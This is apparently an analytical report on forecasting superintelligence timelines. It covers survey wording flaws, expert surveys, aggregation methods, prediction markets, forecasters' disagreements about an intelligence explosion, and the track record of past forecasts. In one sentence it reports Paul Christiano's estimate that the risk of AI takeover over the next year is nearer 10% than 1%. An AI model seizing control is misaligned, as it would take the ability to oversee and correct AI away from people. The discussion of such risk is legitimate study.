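A question in LEAP's first wave, in 2025, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the figure was the share of panellists they expected to choose that scenario.

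*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the survey did not ask panellists for probabilities. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote might think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario will give the same answer, "30%", as one who is 99% sure.

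A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability *p*, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

An answer of 23% then means *p* is 19%. If the panellist expects a more divided panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the same answer means *p* is 7.5%. The answer equals *p* only if the panellist expects a unanimous panel in each case and averages over the two cases. A panellist who expects unanimity but reports the most likely result would answer 0% for any *p* below one half.

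A LEAP researcher replied that the panel's later judgement served as a proxy for the truth, a recognised technique for questions with no objective answer. The researcher agreed to add the words "best matching" but still thought it fair to describe the figure as a probability. The physicist titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, also raised the issue with the institute. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". titotal then published *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which separates the questions that the original wording had conflated.

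Another criticism in the forum post was that the lowest of the three scenarios was already ambitious, which might have raised everyone's expectations. The LEAP researcher replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Measuring any such effect would require giving a similar group a different set of scenarios.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on a future vote of the panel, but it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree. Its 80% is therefore a probability, though of the vote's outcome rather than of AGI itself.

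### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. It ran the latest in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

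| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has shortened by 27 years since the 2016 survey; it would have shortened by eight if they had kept to their 2016 date. Their date for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then 2098, but in the latest survey it was still 56 years later than their date for HLMI.

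The early part of the 2023 forecast gets less attention than its median, which was more than twenty years off. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 10% chance of HLMI (a machine that could do every task) by 2027, four years after the survey. It gives full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037.

The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the respondents had not seen the AI agents that led other forecasters to shorten their timelines in 2026. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find respondents.

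### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the surveys randomly assign each respondent one of two forms of the question. The fixed-years form asks for the chance of HLMI within a set number of years, and the other asks how long it will take to reach a set chance. The next table shows the median raw answers from 2023, as listed by Adamczewski, arranged by probability.

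| Chance of HLMI | Wait, when asked for years | Wait, when asked for a chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | – | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | – |

Asking researchers how likely HLMI is by a given year, rather than in which year it reaches a given probability, doubled the expected wait at both probability levels where the two forms can be compared. Researchers asked for a year put a 10% chance of HLMI at about 2028, while similar researchers asked for a probability put it at 2033. Narrower milestones show the same pattern. For automating a shop assistant's job, the median answer among respondents asked for a probability was 50% by 2043, but only about 15% of those asked for a year named 2043 or later.

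Nobody has established the reason, but one possibility is that asking for the year with a 10% chance of HLMI implies that such a year exists, and respondents who think HLMI is absurdly far off still have to give an answer. Respondents asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero, and at least 15% did.

For a deadline such as the end of 2029, the fixed-years form gives decision-makers the number they need, but people are bad at expressing small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When respondents gave odds of "1 in X" and saw some familiar rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The LEAP researcher sees this as a special problem with measuring very low probabilities, which is probably right.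 But the problem also affects anyone who thinks superintelligence by 2029 is very unlikely, so an answer of 2% from such a person may mean little more than that they don't expect it.

### Averaging people who disagree

To combine the two forms, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves at each date. In 2023 it combined 1,714 responses about HLMI this way, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

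The method of averaging matters most for early dates, where forecasters disagree by the largest factors. Suppose five forecasters give superintelligence by 2029 a chance of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17%, and the median is 5%. A third method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and takes their geometric mean, which is equivalent to a probability of 4.4%. If the most sceptical forecaster drops from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes and the median stays the same, but the third method's result falls to 1.8%. If that forecaster says zero, the third method gives zero, however confident the others are.

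The mean is the right number for someone who thinks one of the five is correct but has no idea which. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are. The geometric mean gives extreme answers a lot of weight, which is sensible only if the people giving them have good reasons. It fails on the researcher surveys because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in nearly every year.

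A minority with very short timelines can therefore produce the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 even if most people put the chance near zero, so the figure doesn't necessarily reflect the typical researcher's view. The raw answers show the same skew. For HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, and at least 15% of respondents said 50% or more.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey using medians, and also merged HLMI with full automation of labour:

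| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean (as published) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Both milestones, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The date for a one-in-five chance moves by 17 years, even though the survey answers are the same. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and recommends showing the spread of opinion alongside any average. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, so no single figure represents researchers' opinion very well.

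### From human-level AI to superintelligence

One older survey did cover the step from HLMI to superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups, including participants in AGI conferences and the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and got 170 replies. They published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts uses. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of it, and within thirty years.

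The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. These are almost what a constant hazard would produce. If the chance is 10% in every two-year period, then the chance within thirty years is

1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup> = 79%.

The typical respondent seemed to expect a steady chance of about 5% a year that superintelligence would follow human-level AI, rather than an intelligence explosion. The mean answers were 19% and 62%, so some people expected a much faster takeoff than the median suggests, and others a much slower one. The median answer for two years was 15% among the conference participants and 5% among the most-cited researchers.

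The 10% is a poor guide to takeoff in 2026. A machine that matches a typical worker is further from superintelligence than one that matches the best AI researchers, so the answers are not comparable with Lifland's 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder. Respondents also answered before anyone had built a large language model. The question is still a good one, and forecasters would learn more from a new survey that paired it with a modern definition of HLMI than from another median date.

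### Who gets asked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated long-run risks and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, with AGI counted as existing if Bostrom affirmed that it did. The tournament finished a month before ChatGPT came out. By spring 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (80% × 50%), nearly double the earlier figure for 2050, though they used a different definition.

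Volunteers interested in AI forecasting are at the other extreme. In an open online survey about AI progress in 2025, their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That milestone is close to superintelligence, yet the date is decades earlier than LEAP's for AGI. But the respondents were self-selected, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior, with shortish timelines.

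Anthropic's staff also expect faster AI progress than the American public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also think AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers think this about their own jobs. Staff may know more because they use the best systems every day, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

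Profession explains little of the disagreement within a broad panel. In LEAP's first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, describes a similar result from a 2026 study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues. They asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for 2030, and found that answers were broadly similar across the groups but varied widely within each one. A new panel with a different mix of professions would therefore probably produce similar numbers, but one recruited from AI companies or forecasting forums might not.

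Cybernews, a technology news site, did ask about superintelligence by name in October 2026, in an online poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25. Another 5.9%, or about six people, said it already existed, although the poll defined it as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of fields. The percentages are shares of respondents, so, like LEAP's 23%, they can't be read as the chance of superintelligence by any date.

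### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a forecasting website whose users compete for points. It combines their forecasts with a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its best-known question on this subject asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system must do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person
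- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot
- score at least 75% on every subject in a large exam-style benchmark, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

In December 2024 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of such a system by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of forecasting markets in the 2030s. So Metaculus users' dates apparently stayed the same or moved later, while researchers' and panellists' dates moved earlier.

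These dates are hard to use because the Metaculus question could resolve before or after superintelligence arrives. An AI that outclassed every scientist alive would not resolve the question if it could not control a robot hand well enough to pass the model car test. In December 2025 Metaculus users did not expect household robots that can do various chores until mid-2032, so robotics may well determine the date. The other three tests are much easier than anything in the definition of superintelligence, and a system could pass all four without being a superhuman researcher.

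Traders in prediction markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents looks like a 30% chance. Kalshi, an American exchange, has listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. They depend on an announcement by one company, which has commercial and legal reasons to make it early, late or never. If a rival built superintelligence first, the contracts could still pay nothing.

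Even a perfectly worded contract would have a misleading price, because traders have to wait for their money. Suppose safe bonds pay 5% a year. A 30% chance of $1 in three years' time is worth

0.30 / 1.05³ = $0.26

today, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Waiting also protects prices that are too high. Say that a contract on superintelligence by the end of 2029 trades at 10 cents when the true chance is 3%. Betting against it costs 90 cents and returns 97 cents on average, a gain of about 2.5% a year. A trader who can get 5% from a bond has no reason to correct the price, so a low price on a distant event shows only that the chance is low, not how low.

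The last difficulty is peculiar to events this large, since superintelligence could change what a dollar is worth to its owner. Let *v* be the value of a dollar in a world with superintelligence, compared with a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring interest, a trader who thinks the chance is *p* will find a fair price to be

*pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose two traders both believe *p* is 30%. For one, *v* is one half because he expects to be either rich or dead, so his fair price is 18 cents. For the other, *v* is two because he expects to lose his job to AI and need the winnings, so his fair price is 46 cents. To infer traders' beliefs from the price, an observer would have to know how they expect to live after superintelligence arrives, and whether they think anyone would be left to pay them.

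## Why do forecasters who see the same evidence disagree?

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI forecasters and asked how soon to expect superintelligence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on more than he thought they would (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

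The table lists their answers alongside other forecasts from 2026. Patel's forecast is from Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Paul Christiano's is from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, and Jack Clark's is from a one-line entry in the show notes of Shapira (2026), *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*.

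| Forecaster | Date | What arrives | Deadline | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark (Anthropic) | May | "Recursive self-improvement" | End of 2028 | 60% | None given |
| Scott Alexander | June | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | End of 2027 | 25% | No catastrophe or pause |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | Expects it, no figure | None given |
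| Zvi Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | No slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | November | AI much better than humans at almost everything | November 2027 | About one in three | No slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November | AI more competent than any human expert | End of 2028 | Over 50% | No substantial slowdown |
| Ege Erdil | November | The same | End of 2028 | About 20% | None given |
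| Ege Erdil | November | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | None given |

### Which gaps are real?

Some of these forecasts differ less than they appear to. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI as good as the best experts in every field, which is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), one step below superintelligence. He thinks AI at that level could plausibly arrive in 2027, the year Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

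Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives superintelligence a one in three chance. His forecast is compatible with Mowshowitz's. A superintelligence is also a SAR, so anyone who accepts Christiano's figure must give a SAR at least that chance by the same date, and Mowshowitz gives it slightly more. Christiano's figure is also just below the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028.

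Clark's 60% is twice the probability Redwood Research gave in 2026 for fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. But "recursive self-improvement" is a loose term, and if Clark meant something short of full automation, both forecasts could be right.

Accounting for differences in what people are predicting can also widen the gap between their forecasts. Christiano gives a higher probability than Alexander does to a much harder achievement, with a slightly earlier deadline. But five months passed between the two forecasts, and Christiano says he had recently changed his mind because of how well AI was doing at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic.

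Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same event and the same deadline, so most of their gap reflects a real disagreement. Kokotajlo assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down. If Erdil's 20% allows for, say, a one in four chance of a slowdown that would rule the event out, his probability assuming no such slowdown is 27%, still about half of Kokotajlo's.

These forecasters differ more in their medians than in the odds they give for 2029. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, Erdil recalled comparing timelines with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra in November 2023. Erdil's expected wait was about three times Cotra's, and hers was about three times Kokotajlo's, so Erdil's was roughly ten times Kokotajlo's. Three years later the ratio had hardly changed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in about a year, and Erdil put full automation about 13 years away. But anyone making a decision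 before 2029 needs the odds for 2029, and those differ by a factor of two or three.

If we treat Erdil's two targets as one, his figures imply a hazard of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year afterwards. This drop makes sense for someone who thinks that AI research will either become self-reinforcing soon or not for a long time.

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements about AGI to three questions, which they call cruxes. The capability crux is whether scaling up today's methods is enough to reach AGI or whether it needs a fundamentally new idea. The takeoff crux is how fast AI improves once it matches people at key tasks. The diffusion crux is how quickly very capable AI would change the economy. Only capability and takeoff bear directly on whether superintelligence will exist by 2029, so someone who strongly doubts that AI will change the economy quickly can still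 think superintelligence by that date is likely.

### From mathematics to messy work

AI has improved fastest at problems whose answers a computer can check, and Patel argues that AI research consists largely of such problems. He concedes that mathematics does not, because its goal is understanding, and he quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and an AI company has less use for theory for its own sake than for a training method that produces a better model, which it can test by measurement.

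Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already worked out its main ingredient. If patiently recombining known ideas can produce advances that large, an AI that is very good at recombining ideas wouldn't need genius to make them.

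One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that this skips the hard part of building AGI. She thinks most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game, and creating the data and practice tasks to go with them. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he cites a study he helped fund, which compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-made text. Machine-learning researchers do that work themselves, so an AI that could replace them could do it too.

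The reply is most convincing for the first stage of training, where predicting text is both the measure and the goal. There is no equally clean measure of whether an AI can run a project for three months. Patel himself says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He doesn't expect research skill to transfer directly to video editing.

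Sceptics can point out that AI's apparent ability depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, although it had expected a factor of four. On a random selection of tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is shorter than on METR's. The research that AI has done best also had a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude agents working on how to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

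Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time has a similar limit. The company had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, so the figure shows progress from one model to the next but not that the model has better judgement than the researchers. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. One employee who trains the base models said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another still trusted their own sense of which ideas were worth trying, but wasn't at all sure the advantage would last.

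Some sceptics say that today's methods can't reach general intelligence at any scale. Sarma and colleagues' main example is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. LeCun argues that language models have no internal model of the world and can't really plan. The strongest version of this view holds that such systems also couldn't invent the designs that would replace them, so automating research would only produce more systems of the same kind. But models have improved very regularly with scale over many orders of magnitude, and nobody has a principled reason why this should stop at any particular point. Anthropic adds that ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

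OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks could give one side reason to change its forecast within a year. In October 2026 they implied an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. If that doubles every four months, as the benchmarks suggest, it will reach about two hours by October 2027. If it keeps its recent pace of one doubling in 19 months, it will reach 25 minutes. A two-hour horizon would be strong evidence against the claim that benchmark gains don't carry over to research work. A 25-minute horizon would make it hard to believe that research will be automated in 2027 or 2028.

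### Erdil's case against a fast takeoff

Erdil told Patel that he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believes in a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of natural data. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fizzling out, and ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for a high probability, and gives it 10% to 20% over the next three years.

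He expects chips and data to matter as much as clever researchers, for several reasons. In an earlier exchange with the forecaster Matthew Barnett, he argued that AI's breakthroughs in games, language and reasoning came during a decade in which computing power grew by about nine orders of magnitude. At the four- to sixfold annual growth in training compute that Sarma and colleagues report, growing by another nine orders of magnitude would take 12 to 15 years. More compute might also improve the wrong abilities, for instance by letting AI read longer documents without making it better at pursuing a goal. And nobody has much data on how people carry out long plans.

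In April 2025, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had AI timelines of 2045 or later. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". He explained that machines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and no single one of these changes caused the revolution.

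Barnett replied that there may be only one or two large obstacles left, such as acting independently over long periods, so AI might not need another decade like the last. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that the weaknesses Erdil has in mind, including AI's need for far more data than people need, will then "melt away relatively quickly". This reply is strong if automated researchers speed up progress, but whether they will is the point in dispute.

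Two forecasters can reach very different probabilities by disagreeing about a single input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both give a 75% chance that AI research becomes fully automated early enough to affect AI progress before 2029. If one gives a 70% chance that a large acceleration would follow and the other gives 25%, their probabilities of superhuman AI before 2029 are 52% and 19%.

The recent evidence partly supports both sides. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as guessing that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each further unit of progress has cost more than the last. As Naam summarises their work, rising spending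 and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR ruled out only training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

OpenAI's numbers seem to fit Erdil's view better. Its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work for every day a researcher works, an elevenfold increase. Yet on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. The acceleration may be this small partly because faster research usually takes time to raise scores.

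OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, accepting a 40% loss of people implies that researchers think the agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). The true figure is probably lower, because a team that loses its least essential members loses less than 40% of its output. Even 1.7 times is well below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers typically reported in March 2026. The answers also suggest that OpenAI's researchers would find it harder to lose a given share of their computing power than the same share of their colleagues, which is roughly what Erdil would predict.

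In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson disagree about some of the bottlenecks and note that the data needed to settle these questions are inside the AI companies. The public index will still be informative. If agents do ten times as much work in 2027 and OpenAI's scores still rise by about 15 points a year, Erdil's 20% will look too high. If the scores start rising by 30 or 40 points a year while the supply of chips grows at its usual rate, Erdil should move his estimate most of the way to Kokotajlo's.

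Christiano accepts part of Erdil's premise. In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But he thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that machine learning could go the same way because companies are investing so much more in automating it. He says the current pace can't last indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years. He told Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed.

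### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reason from the history of technology. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay, they treat AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the economy over decades and that people can remain in control of it, not that it is unimportant.

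Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes that run at different speeds. A better model speeds up only the first. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic AI still has to satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its staff. Companies often have to pay for such changes years before they become more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve, because many skills can be learned only by doing the work, where trials are slow and mistakes are expensive.

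Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the concept of superintelligence. They want to compare AI with people who also have AI, because people owe their power over the world mostly to their tools. Some tasks may also leave little room to improve on good human performance, because chance largely decides the outcome. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

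Much of this argument is about how AI gets used rather than whether it exists. Sarma and colleagues say that "economic skeptics", including Narayanan and Kapoor, can hold quite short timelines for the technology itself. An intelligence explosion inside one company wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI. The part of the argument that bears on superintelligence is the claim that AI can learn many skills only through slow trials. People like Kokotajlo reject this claim most firmly because they expect automated research to produce AI that learns quickly from little experience.

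Some reply that adoption could be fast because a superhuman system might solve its own deployment problems, by adapting to each office or learning on the job. In an Epoch AI conversation about 2040, one speaker says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice. Another jokes that their suggestion of 10% growth a year by 2035 will sound insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI people. Alexander takes a middle position in Astral Codex Ten, giving a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance within ten years. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread in this way.

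The remaining dispute is over how much a general pattern should count against detailed evidence from inside AI companies. People who trust the pattern can argue that enthusiasts for a new technology always have detailed reasons to think it is different. They can add that the inside evidence comes largely from companies with an interest in the answer, and that METR's most persuasive data on Anthropic are not public. The other side can argue that electricity could not do research on itself, so we can't learn from its history what happens when AI does most AI research.

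The weight a forecaster gives each view can matter more than anything within either view. Suppose forecasters estimate a 2% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 from the historical pattern and a 50% chance from the inside evidence. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 26%. Giving the historical estimate 80% of the weight gives about 12%, and giving it 20% gives about 40%. Changing the inside estimate from 50% to 60% would raise the equally weighted forecast by only five points. Alexander says he deliberately leaves room for the normal-technology view in his own forecast because smart people hold it.

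Narayanan and Kapoor have made a testable claim about the limits of AI performance. An AI that repeatedly and clearly beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections and wars would undermine it, but would not show that takeoff will be fast. The best evidence for a fast takeoff would be a company that had automated nearly all of its research and was improving several times faster as a result. If a company automated that much of its research and still improved at the old pace for two years, the historical pattern would deserve much more weight than Kokotajlo gives it.

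### Allowing for unknown mistakes

All these forecasters know their models could be wrong in ways they haven't thought of. Forecasters usually respond to this by widening the forecast, but that doesn't always make early arrival less likely. The next table gives the chance of arrival within three years for two lognormal forecasts, a narrow one with a log standard deviation of 0.5 and a wide one with a log standard deviation of 1.

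| Median | Narrow curve | Wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 92% | 76% |
| 5 years | 15% | 30% |

Widening both distributions lowers the first forecaster's odds and doubles the second's. So a sceptic who puts the probability as low as 1% has a reason to raise it if they think the models are unreliable.

Lifland has instead moved his dates later to allow for what his model leaves out. The case for this is that unexpected obstacles delay most large projects, and few finish early by accident. Alexander lists some possible obstacles. Improving AI may be harder at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. AI may also need a better memory than its developers can improvise, or the world may run short of computing power around 2028. For dates after 2045, he adds the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

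But models can also leave out things that speed progress up, and this has caused several recent surprises. Christiano says his most obvious forecasting error has been expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacks people who justified short timelines with straight lines on graphs, but in a 2026 note its author admits to having apparently been wrong. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly wrong to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he worries that some people have overreacted and now treat it as the baseline.

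Short forecasts will face a test in mid-2027. Redwood Research proposed that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" would be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate virtually all of AI research and development, or the other kinds of work the prediction covers. Staff at AI companies should be able to judge the research part fairly easily. If the prediction fails, that would be a good reason to push short forecasts later, but not by much, because even Kokotajlo puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at only slightly better than even.

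### Trading inputs

Two forecasters who use the same model can find out where they disagree by running it with each other's inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder (AC) was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Kokotajlo thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year takes about 11 doublings, so if the doubling time stays constant, this difference accounts for five or six months of the two-year gap. The rest must come from other inputs, such as the horizon an AC needs, or from adjustments they made outside the model.

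When people also disagree about the structure of the model, they need to swap that too. The forecast published with *AI 2027* provides an example, with its two thresholds for a superhuman coder and its two kinds of curve. These are the months needed from a 15-minute horizon, leaving out any speed-up from AI's own research:

| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | Difference due to the threshold |
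|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| **Difference due to the curve** | **16** | **36** | |

If one forecaster uses the steady curve with Lifland's threshold and gets 73 months, and another uses the accelerating curve with Jurkovic's threshold and gets 29, their forecasts are 44 months apart. Agreeing on the threshold first removes 28 months of the gap, so the disagreement appears to be mostly about inputs. Agreeing on the curve first removes 36 months, so it appears to be mostly about structure. Neither order is the correct one, so they should calculate the forecast for all four combinations of curve and threshold before arguing about which issue matters more.

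The same method could test Erdil's account of his disagreement with Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Model includes an input for how much a shortage of chips limits research. Someone could replace Kokotajlo's value for that input with Erdil's estimate, keep his other inputs, and recalculate the probability for the end of 2028. If it fell from over 50% to about 20%, the two would disagree mainly about a number that an AI company could measure by giving some research teams more agents and others more chips. If it barely changed, Erdil's doubts would have to concern another input or something the model doesn't contain.

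## How accurate have short-range AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence yet, but many forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and other things whose outcomes are now known. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues complained that the field had too few resolved forecasts to show whether anyone's probabilities were reliable. More forecasts have resolved since then, and in most cases AI has progressed faster than people expected.

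### Benchmarks and revenue

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with the forecasts of several groups. He included his own forecasts as a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
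| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

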